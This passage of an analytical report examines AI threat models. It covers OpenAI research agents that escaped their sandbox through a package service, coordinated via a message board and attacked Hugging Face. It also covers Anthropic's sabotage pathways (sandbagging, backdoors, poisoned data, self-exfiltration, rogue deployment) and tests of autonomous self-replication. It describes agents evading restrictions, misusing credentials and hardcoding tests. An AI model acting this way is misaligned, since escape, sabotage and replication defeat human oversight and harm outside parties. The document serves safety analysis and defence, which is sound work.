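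On the other hand, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 used the board. With 20,000 independent runs, a flaw that one run in 10,000 would find has about an 86% chance of being found. As with Anthropic's break-ins, a likelihood that is Low for a single run can be High for the whole programme of tests.

### What OpenAI now recommends

OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed in a straight line or are limited by human attention. It applies this to outside attackers as well as its own agents, because criminals may soon run similar groups of agents on purpose. It also says no single control "should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and calls for several independent safeguards for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and response.

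For its own research environment, OpenAI says it is introducing the following:

- high-risk runs have no route to the open internet, whether directly or through another system
- untrusted model code runs inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network isolation
- any shared service that could offer a less protected way out is isolated, restricted or replaced
- automated monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign
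- OpenAI's own models repeatedly test whether the safeguards still hold

In July, the network restrictions and the separation between runs were not independent, because both depended on the package service. The agents could therefore defeat both by misusing one component. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had never needed access to such a service. They could have asked a person or another agent to place the packages in a read-only location, which would have removed both the message board and the route out of the environment. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment after the attack. Keirstead also said the environment appeared to have had no monitoring, but OpenAI's later report shows that monitoring existed and that people misjudged what it found.

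The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the new monitors. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but in June responders had an alert, connected it with the right test and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also drawing up triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs, so its procedures would cover runs as a group.

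OpenAI is changing its training too, and reports that its models' behaviour depends heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments with its production harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the original rate. This suggests that a test of hacking ability can keep some safeguards on, as long as they don't interfere with the skill being measured. But instructions alone are unlikely to be enough, since METR found that the original prompts clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, and the agents discussed that restriction at length while looking for ways round it.

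### Unforeseen, or ranked too low?

OpenAI has reasons to call the attack unforeseen. The company describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and the agents used flaws in Artifactory that nobody had reported. A few days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that engineers don't always know all their models' capabilities (Cirrone, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*).

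Press reports suggest that people inside OpenAI had seen at least part of the danger. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had been warned that its way of training models might lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Earlier tests had shown that models could escape their environments. The same Financial Times account, excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, describes testing and security staff as unsurprised by the attack but "freaked out". OpenAI acknowledged The Stack's questions about its sandboxes and monitoring but did not answer them.

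In September, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported on emails in which two employees told executives, months before the attack, that new models lacked appropriate monitoring during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes any security concern seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" in developing its security practices.

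The warnings come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom spoke after the attack, when it is easy to remember a general worry as a prediction. The emails, as reported, were about monitoring and did not describe a group of agents attacking another company. But OpenAI had publicly disclosed a precedent in May, when it said that an internal model had got round its sandbox restrictions to post test results on GitHub (Fortune, 2026).

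OpenAI's timeline is stronger evidence than any of these accounts. By 26 May, one of its teams had seen the message board and the internet access, and by 5 July its responders knew that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI therefore foresaw the threat of escape but ranked it too low. Forsal.pl's *Model OpenAI przełamał zabezpieczenia. Eksperci mówią o „sygnale ostrzegawczym”*, which relays the Financial Times in Polish, reports that a person connected with OpenAI similarly blamed an underestimate of the model's capabilities and inadequate security preparation.

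The public record does not show, however, that anyone at OpenAI had described the joint attack on an outside company in advance, though its parts were visible. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. One team had made the observation and another had the authority to act on it, but apparently nobody used the observation to revise the threat model.

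The takeover that responders discovered on 5 July should have triggered a revision of the threat model. OpenAI treated it as a fault to repair, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests two days later. As with the OpenClaw container, closing one route did little while the agents could find another. Revising the model would have meant asking why so many agents were looking for a way out and what else the package service allowed them to do. That might have led OpenAI to remove the service before restarting the tests, rather than only after the attack.

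## Anthropic's risk reports: limiting the scope to the gravest outcomes

Every few months, Anthropic publishes a threat model in which the threat source is its own AI. Anthropic's models write code, generate training data and help with research inside the company, which gives them much of the access an employee has. The company's security monitoring is aimed mainly at outside attackers and malicious staff, and Anthropic claims only that this monitoring may also limit a misbehaving model. Nobody could list everything such a model might do, so Anthropic limits the scope to a few of the gravest outcomes and gives reasons for leaving out the rest.

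People outside Anthropic are also interested in this kind of modelling. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) collected rankings from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts for *AI Security Priorities*. Threat modelling for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important priorities. Gekker and two of the co-authors work for Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's test environments, and they disclose that it sells the kind of services the paper recommends.

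### From a pilot to a regular report

The series began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that the model acts autonomously against its developer's intentions and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 applied the same approach to Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly the same text became a chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, followed in April, and a second Risk Report in August.

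Anthropic's Risk Reports assess all of the company's models together, including those it never releases, along with the safeguards around them. They differ from system cards, each of which accompanies the release of one model and concentrates on what that model can do.

The February Risk Report also covers automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Only the sabotage chapter treats the AI as an insider, and it describes its pathways, setting and exclusions in enough detail for outside readers to question them.

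### Eight pathways to catastrophe

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using powerful access inside an organisation to autonomously exploit, manipulate or tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The model might do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or in a few unusual situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

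The eight pathways are intermediate outcomes rather than catastrophes in themselves. Anthropic chose them because it expects that the overwhelming majority of the catastrophic risk in scope would have to pass through one of them, or through something similar that the same safeguards would address. The last two columns show how much weight Anthropic gives to the model being unlikely to try and to monitoring catching it if it did.

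| | Pathway | What the model would do | Frequency / complexity | Unlikely to try | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffuse sandbagging | Deliberately do safety research a little badly, many times | High / low | Strong | Weak |
| 2 | Targeted sabotage | Spoil a few important safety experiments or systems | Low / high | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3 | Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses for later models to use | Low / high | Moderate | Moderate |
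| 4 | Poisoned training data | Give a successor model harmful goals | Moderate / moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| 5 | Self-exfiltration | Copy a model to an outside server and keep it running | Low / high | Moderate | Moderate |
| 6 | Rogue internal deployment | Run an unmonitored copy on Anthropic's computers | Moderate / high | Moderate | Weak |
| 7 | Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine research where another company uses Claude | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
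| 8 | Decision sabotage in governments | Skew the information that reaches officials | High / moderate | Strong | Weak |

Frequency is how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity is how difficult the hardest action would be. If a pathway needs frequent misbehaviour, the model should show a consistent tendency that Anthropic's tests of its goals and conduct would pick up. If it needs a difficult action, the model would probably fail visibly before it succeeded, and a handful of clear attempts could lead Anthropic to restrict or withdraw it. Neither argument helps much when a single easy action would be enough. None of the eight pathways has that rating, but one in the pilot did.

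Anthropic combines several reassurances because no single one is sufficient. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the pilot's team found it inadequate for current models to use the usual three separate arguments (the model can't do it, wouldn't do it or couldn't get away with it). It notes that these models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

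### The setting and the exclusions

Six of the eight pathways concern the use of models inside Anthropic. Staff used Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and safeguards, both with and without a person operating it. According to Anthropic, its models are likely to get many of the most powerful affordances first inside the company, where large amounts of computing power are available and sabotage could most affect the future of AI. It considers governments the largest source of the remaining risk after AI developers.

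In describing this setting, Anthropic concedes that employees are a poor check on the model's commands, because almost everything they review is harmless and they grow less careful. An AI supervisor flags about 10,000 cases a week, other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic tested the supervisor on 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, and it caught 91% of them. This part of the description therefore includes a record of how it was checked, unlike the "no internet access" entry in the cyber tests, although Anthropic calls the check an early pilot.

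Anthropic leaves most harms to other teams and documents. These harms include political bias, child safety, effects on jobs, the use of Claude in cyberattacks, and sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The pilot also excluded threats in which people's intentional harmful actions are central. Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks produces stronger safeguards than spreading attention across many, and that some of those safeguards will also work against other risks.

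Anthropic selects a few threats by looking for those that are both potentially very damaging and highly likely, and to which AI clearly contributes beyond what other technologies already make possible. It compares each scenario with history and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless AI is likely to change the pattern. It also favours threats that give little early warning, because prevention matters more for them, and threats where preparing for one would help it prepare for others.

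Anthropic protects its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against most criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. It set this limit with people in mind, but a capable model with wide access may be closer to a sophisticated insider than to an unsophisticated one. Anthropic therefore counts weight security as only a weak reassurance against self-exfiltration.

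### Four tests for a critical objective

Anthropic's reasoning suggests four tests that help to decide whether an outcome is a critical objective, though Anthropic does not publish them as a checklist.

To judge severity, Anthropic looks for outcomes that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. If a catastrophe has likelihood *p* and would do harm *H*, the expected harm is *pH*. Sabotage that raises the likelihood to 1.5*p* adds 0.5*pH*, half the expected harm of the original threat, so an outcome can be severe even if it injures nobody.

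Anthropic is less worried about targeted sabotage of research than about rogue internal deployment, partly because staff could undo most of the damage from sabotage if they caught it reasonably quickly. A single successful rogue deployment could have serious consequences.

To be in scope, an outcome must be reachable, meaning possible for this model in this setting. Anthropic considered sabotage very unlikely if models could not do complex work reliably and people reviewed everything, but highly plausible if models did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

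**Passage.** Graver harms would have to pass through the outcome, so that preventing it also prevents them.

A threat model can defer outcomes that the agents cannot yet cause. Among those they can cause, it should include any that is severe and hard to reverse, or that would have to happen before a graver harm could. The table applies these tests to four outcomes inside an AI developer.

| Outcome | Severe? | Hard to reverse? | Reachable? | Do graver harms pass through it? | Decision |
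|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives its successor harmful goals through training data | Yes, by making a catastrophe likelier | Yes, until somebody detects it | Yes, models write and edit training data | Yes | Keep |
| An unmonitored copy runs on company computers for weeks | Yes, for the same reason | Partly, since staff can shut it down once they find it | Yes, with difficulty | Yes | Keep |
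| A model leaks the company's trade secrets | For the company, but probably not for the world | Yes | Yes, easily | Mostly not | Drop |
| A model overwrites shared code without permission | No | No, if an earlier version survives | Yes, Opus 4.6 has very rarely tried | No | Drop |

The decision on trade secrets depends on whose losses count. For the dental practice, a leak of treatment records would be a critical objective, because it is severe, permanent and within the agent's reach. An organisation that borrows these tests has to set its own severity threshold first, because Anthropic's would exclude almost everything that could ruin a small business.

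### What Anthropic changed

The February report omits one of the pilot's nine pathways, "leaks that sabotage the AI developer", which Anthropic had rated low in frequency and complexity. It was the pathway the company felt least able to rule out, and the one furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. Dropping it is consistent with the severity test, but it was also the only pathway that a single easy action could complete, so the remaining list looks more manageable than the original.

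Anthropic also changed the weight it gave some of its reassurances. For five of the eight remaining pathways, at least one reassurance counts for less than before or no longer appears in the summary table. Anthropic downgraded monitoring from strong to moderate against self-exfiltration and from moderate to weak in governments. The pilot estimated that sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard, because people took part in all critical work. In February, Anthropic estimated that sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple that time, and downgraded this reassurance from moderate to weak.

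The likely reason is that the models had improved. Opus 4 often made clear errors on autonomous tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, while Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at work that would take a specialist hours. Yet the overall rating stayed at "very low but not negligible". Several small changes can leave a rating on a coarse scale unchanged, as with MATRA's three grades.

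The February report also lists findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions. These are revision triggers set in advance, and several have numbers attached:

- a new model with an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace
- a new model trained with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes (rounds of trial and feedback)
- a use of the model, on one of the eight pathways, that fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully observe
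- a critical safety or security function in which the model does nearly all the important work and no expert routinely reviews it in depth

Anthropic also reopens the assessment if it intends to use a newly fine-tuned model widely, because even a small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour.

The April update includes a smaller correction of scope. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures like those it had identified in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

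### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It kept the eight pathways but changed their names slightly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the argument claim by claim and finds that the claims still led Anthropic to "very low". Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become more uncertain.

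The two ratings are not quite comparable because they cover different models. February's analysis centred on Opus 4.6, while the August report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

The definition of the threat also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in August Anthropic excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, which should lower the rating if anything. The August definition also covers significantly harmful outcomes rather than catastrophic ones, which should raise it. The August report separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor, as low. The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz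 notes, the overall rating must be at least "low".

The change is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's models became more dangerous and better evidence that the company became less sure they were safe. Anthropic could have separated the two by rating the new models under both February's definition and August's. Any team that changes its scope and its system in the same revision could do this.

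Ratings in system cards need similar care. The August report covers events only up to 15 July, so its rating excludes Claude Opus 5, which came out later that month. If system cards repeat the company-wide rating, one from July and one from September could give different ratings even though the two models behave alike.

### Who decides what is in scope?

A company that defines the threats from its own product has an interest in choosing threats it can handle. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats. He also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

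Outside review is the main answer to this objection. METR worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) again had an unredacted version for the Opus 4.6 report. It reviewed the text of 11 February and then a revised text received on 3 March, so Anthropic was still changing the document during the review.

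METR's most useful criticism of the scope concerns another chapter of the February Risk Report, on automated research. Anthropic had rated that risk very low, largely because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that AI might speed up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it, and that this could also contribute to the threat. METR, which had no stake in the result, noticed that Anthropic had defined the threat too narrowly, but had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence.

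But a reviewer who starts from the developer's list may be slow to question it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids this problem because METR chose the threat itself and examined it at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Although METR was free to set its own scope, it also kept the scope narrow and chose rogue deployment, an outcome Anthropic already covered. Its choice gives some support for including the sixth pathway, but none for Anthropic's exclusions.

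Outside review is also not guaranteed. According to the change history of Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers since April 2026. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August report, the trust had not requested a review, even though the rating rose in that report.

### Small harms as early signs

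A narrow scope may also exclude useful warnings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. A single wrong label does little harm, but a model that mislabels data on purpose is engaging in a small-scale version of the behaviour in the fourth pathway. The simulations show that such behaviour can occur but don't measure how often it does in ordinary work.

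Anthropic's own records contain milder examples. In February it reported that Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. It also wrote that staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. In one of the July incidents, a later model, Mythos 5, used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. The earlier behaviour was the same kind of act, though it did not predict that incident, and staff had a reason to give it low priority.

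A harm excluded from the scope can still be useful as evidence. The pilot excluded "test-hardcoding", in which a model writes code that passes a test without solving the problem, but Anthropic still examined whether this behaviour had spread into wider deception. It compared how often a classifier flagged the model's reasoning and comments with how often it flagged full transcripts. If the model had learned to hide its cheating, the first rate should have fallen relative to the second, but the two moved together.

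The February triggers make less use of such evidence because they respond only to major findings or an "egregiously misaligned" action, so a hundred small lapses might never reopen the assessment. Anthropic could add a trigger based on frequency, such as a doubling in the unintended use of credentials between two models. This would take little work, because staff would have to count the small harms but not analyse how each could end in catastrophe.

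### What a short list can miss

Anthropic claims that its eight pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would address, account for the vast majority of the relevant risk. It does not claim that the list is complete. Mowshowitz calls the list useful and necessary but doubts that ruling out eight known pathways rules out the rest, because Anthropic designed its answers with those eight in mind. He would find the argument more convincing if the eight were a "held out test set", meaning cases that nobody had considered while preparing the safeguards.

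A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on coverage. Let *c* be the share of the risk that passes through the listed pathways and *r* the proportion of that share that the safeguards remove. The share of the original risk that remains is:

(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *r*)

If the list covers 95% of the risk and the safeguards remove 90% of that, 14.5% of the total remains. If the list covers only 60%, the same safeguards leave 46%. Improving them until they remove 99% of the listed risk would still leave about 41%, so the company would gain more by looking for missing pathways. The formula assumes that safeguards do nothing about unlisted pathways. Anthropic expects them to reduce that risk too, and the dispute is largely about how much they reduce it.

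The attack on Hugging Face can serve as one held-out case. No pathway on the list describes hundreds of agents attacking an outside company to learn how a scorer works. Anthropic could reply that the attack was not a catastrophe and so falls outside the scope. But the agents also left traces in OpenAI's training, which reinforced their habit of using improvised channels. The result resembles the fourth pathway, poisoned training data, although the agents did not plan to poison anything. The February report also lists "limited opportunity for collusion" among the reasons to trust its assessment of the model, and OpenAI's agents found such an opportunity in a package service. Restrictions on networks and shared storage would help against several of the eight pathways and would have helped here. This supports Anthropic's claim about common safeguards, but the assumption about collusion still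 needed to be reviewed.

An unlimited list of pathways would not solve the problem, because nobody could finish assessing it. According to Bowman, the pilot took six months and needed information from hundreds of people to cover nine pathways in about 60 pages. At that rate, 90 pathways would take five years. Even nine took long enough that, by the time Anthropic finalised the pilot in October 2025, it had newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the assessment did not cover.

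One more pathway would take less time than the average, though, because much of the six months must have gone into evidence about the model and the company's safeguards, which every pathway uses. An extra entry that relies on the same evidence might take days. The time required is therefore a poor reason to leave out a particular outcome that somebody has already noticed, though it is a good reason not to analyse everything. When an incident at another company fits none of the eight pathways, Anthropic could add a ninth or record which of the four tests the outcome fails.

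## Autonomous replication: how a threat's priority changes with evidence

An outcome can stay on a list of critical objectives for years while its priority rises and falls. One example is autonomous replication, in which an AI agent copies itself to other computers, obtains the computing power and money it needs to keep running, and resists attempts to shut it down. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both lowered its rank in their safety policies, while models became much better at it in tests.

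### METR's threat model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety group Palisade Research, reports that METR introduced "rogue replication" as a separate class of threat in November 2024. Under METR's later definition, rogue replication requires an AI system to be able to acquire the resources it needs to operate independently of people, maintain those resources, and evade shutdown. An agent can manage one of these and fail at the next, for example by renting a server with a stolen bank card and then losing the server when the bank cancels the payment.

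By November 2025, METR was treating rogue replication as one of two key precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that month, METR judged rogue replication "very unlikely" over the next six months. The model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. An aggressive projection of the trend raised that task length to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours not enough for rogue replication. It also expected agents to do worse outside the laboratory, where they would have to get past fraud investigators and the police. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

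This ranking had an expiry date and was explicitly conditional on no breakthrough disrupting the trend. A team that quoted "very unlikely" in the summer of 2026 would have been relying on an expired judgement.

METR also seems to have shifted its attention. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists three workstreams for that autumn: overall risk from loss of control, capabilities, and monitoring. None was devoted to replication alone, though the capabilities work would cover much of it. In November 2025, METR warned that agents might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging work at AI developers, without replicating at all. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) then examined rogue deployments inside AI companies, where an agent is already close to the models and the hardware and so can skip several steps that an escaped agent would have to complete.

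### RepliBench and the four abilities

The UK AI Security Institute built a set of tests, RepliBench, that divides the threat into four abilities:

- obtaining a model's weights
- obtaining computing power
- replicating onto that computing power
- persisting there

RepliBench has 20 evaluations made up of simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. Testing the parts of autonomous replication separately is safer than letting an agent attempt the whole process, and it shows where agents fail.

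Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. Pass@10 counts a success if at least one of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt is enough for a score of 50%. A high pass@10 score is therefore more worrying if an agent can keep trying than if its first mistake gets it caught.

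According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11. The Institute considered these two models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without being noticed. The best models were good at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining computing power and money) but struggled to copy themselves onto the hardware and keep their access to it. The Institute had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

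### From the parts to the whole

Suppose replication has five stages, and an agent succeeds at each 60% of the time. If the stages are independent and the agent gets one attempt at each, the chance of completing all five is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

The average across the stages is still 60%, so it says little about the likelihood of the whole. The result also changes a great deal with the assumptions, as these invented cases show:

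| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each stage | 0.6⁵ | 8% |
| Up to two attempts at each stage | (1 − 0.4²)⁵ | 42% |
| Up to three attempts at each stage | (1 − 0.4³)⁵ | 72% |
| Up to three attempts, each starting again from the first stage | 1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)³ | 22% |
| Unlimited attempts, but 30% of failures get the agent shut down | (0.6 ÷ 0.72)⁵ | 40% |
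| One attempt, with half the targets easy (90% per stage) and half hard (30%) | (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) ÷ 2 | 30% |
| One attempt, and a run that passes one stage passes them all | 0.6 | 60% |

Retries help most when the agent can keep its progress after a failure. With three attempts at each stage, it has a 72% chance of completing the whole chain. If it had to start over after every failure, it would need about 16 attempts at the chain to have the same chance.

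Detection limits the value of retries. In the fifth case, each attempt has a 60% chance of success, a 28% chance of failing unnoticed and a 12% chance of failing and being shut down. The agent retries after unnoticed failures, so it eventually passes a stage with probability 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.12), or about 83%, and passes all five stages about 40% of the time. If the defender catches every failure, the chance of passing all five falls back to 8%.

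In the last two cases, the stages are dependent. Each stage still succeeds 60% of the time on average, but a poorly defended target makes every stage easier, so the successes cluster in the same runs. MATRA's scoring rule takes the lowest value among the sub-goals and would give 60%, which is correct only if the same runs succeed at every stage. Dependence can also lower the agent's chance of success, for example if the noisy method it uses to get into a system makes it harder to stay there.

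Testers can avoid guessing how the stages depend on each other by measuring each stage's success rate only among the runs that reached it. Multiplying those rates gives the exact overall success rate in the test. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an agent that found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and copied itself 88% of the time. It puts the chance of a full attack at about 37%, the product of the three rates. The agent had ready-made helper tools for the copying step, so the 88% would probably be lower without them.

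This kind of calculation can cover only the stages on the list. If the five-stage agent must also find a suitable target by itself, and does so 5% of the time, its overall chance of success falls from 8% to 0.4%.

### Tests of the whole chain

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that current systems could not combine the abilities needed for loss of control and use them in sequence over long periods in real environments. Three months later, Air and colleagues published tests in which they told a single agent to carry out a whole sequence: break into a server, copy an AI model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer requests.

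The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well those models can copy a model, but not whether they could have copied their own weights out of their developers' systems.

| Model | Working copy, excluding runs where the model refused | Working copy, counting refusals as failures |
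|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

At each step, between 50% and 100% of the larger Qwen model's runs that got that far succeeded. Because failures added up across the steps, only 9 of the 47 runs without a refusal produced a working copy.

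The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 came mostly from the last step of the chain, getting the copied model to answer requests. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, and in 26 of them it started the software that runs the copied model. Only 6 of those copies answered requests (23%), compared with 29 of 34 for Opus 4.6 (85%). Matching that last rate alone would have raised Opus 4.5's overall success rate from 16% to about 60%. An analyst who saw only its nearly perfect break-in record in late 2025 would have had little warning of how close models were to completing the whole chain.

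In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the sequence took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

The targets were easy, however. Each had one deliberate weakness, no other defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The prompt also named the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which they did not test. The agents behind the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins found their real targets themselves, which is partial evidence that agents can do this, but they were not looking for machines that could run a large model.

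Anthropic's experiments of October 2026 tested whether a replicator could manage without such servers. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters completed many of the steps on ordinary internet-connected devices but struggled with the full sequence. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic also ran a relatively large model, slowly, across 15 cheap Android TV boxes.

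Anthropic expects models small enough to run on smart-home devices to be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This forecast comes from a company that competes with the developers of open models. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

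### When one copy becomes many

The scale of the harm depends on whether the copies multiply faster than people remove them. Let *R* be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down:

*R* = attempts before shutdown × chance of success per attempt

If *R* is below 1, the population dies out. If it is above 1, the population can grow until suitable machines run out or defenders improve.

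In the third round of the chain tests by Air and colleagues, 6% of attempts without a refusal produced a working copy. At that rate, a copy that makes one attempt before defenders remove it has an *R* of 0.06. But each replication took only 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. With one attempt an hour for 10 days, a copy could make 240 attempts, which would produce about 14 copies. To keep *R* below 1 over that period, defenders would have to hold the success rate below 1 in 240, or about 0.4%.

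This calculation favours the agent, because the tests supplied a weak target every time and a real intrusion might be detected much sooner. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly argues that sending so much data through a company's network would be very conspicuous. The speed of detection can matter as much as the model's skill, because even Opus 4.6's 81% would leave *R* below 1 if defenders cut off each copy within an hour.

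Two newer versions of the threat would avoid some of these obstacles. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that text files of about 50 kilobytes define an OpenClaw agent, so it could spread by copying those files without the model's weights. The copy would still need access to a model, and the supplier of a commercial model could cut it off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers agents that pay for their own operation a near-term possibility, and notes that people already use OpenClaw for trading and freelance work. Both versions still require *R* to stay above 1.

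### Why people rank it differently

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. As Air and colleagues recount, the 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the capability thresholds for them. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. By contrast, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, added a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services.

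Anthropic's October warning may be consistent with its policy change. The threshold applied to Anthropic's own models, whereas the warning was mainly about small models that anyone can download and run. A rule about when Anthropic may release Claude would not stop those models.

People who rank the threat high emphasise how hard it would be to reverse. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that a time was approaching when nobody could shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might take over the internet with "a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices, within a year or sooner. The Korea Times reported that his warning surprised security specialists.

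O'Reilly accepts that Palisade's result is probably new but compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects a company network with even moderate monitoring to be much harder, and notes that malware has copied itself for decades. Air and colleagues reply in part that an agent can vary its methods from one machine to the next, which makes it harder to recognise. Existing malware shows that large numbers of insecure devices are available, but it is still unknown whether an AI agent would keep control of them longer than ordinary malware does.

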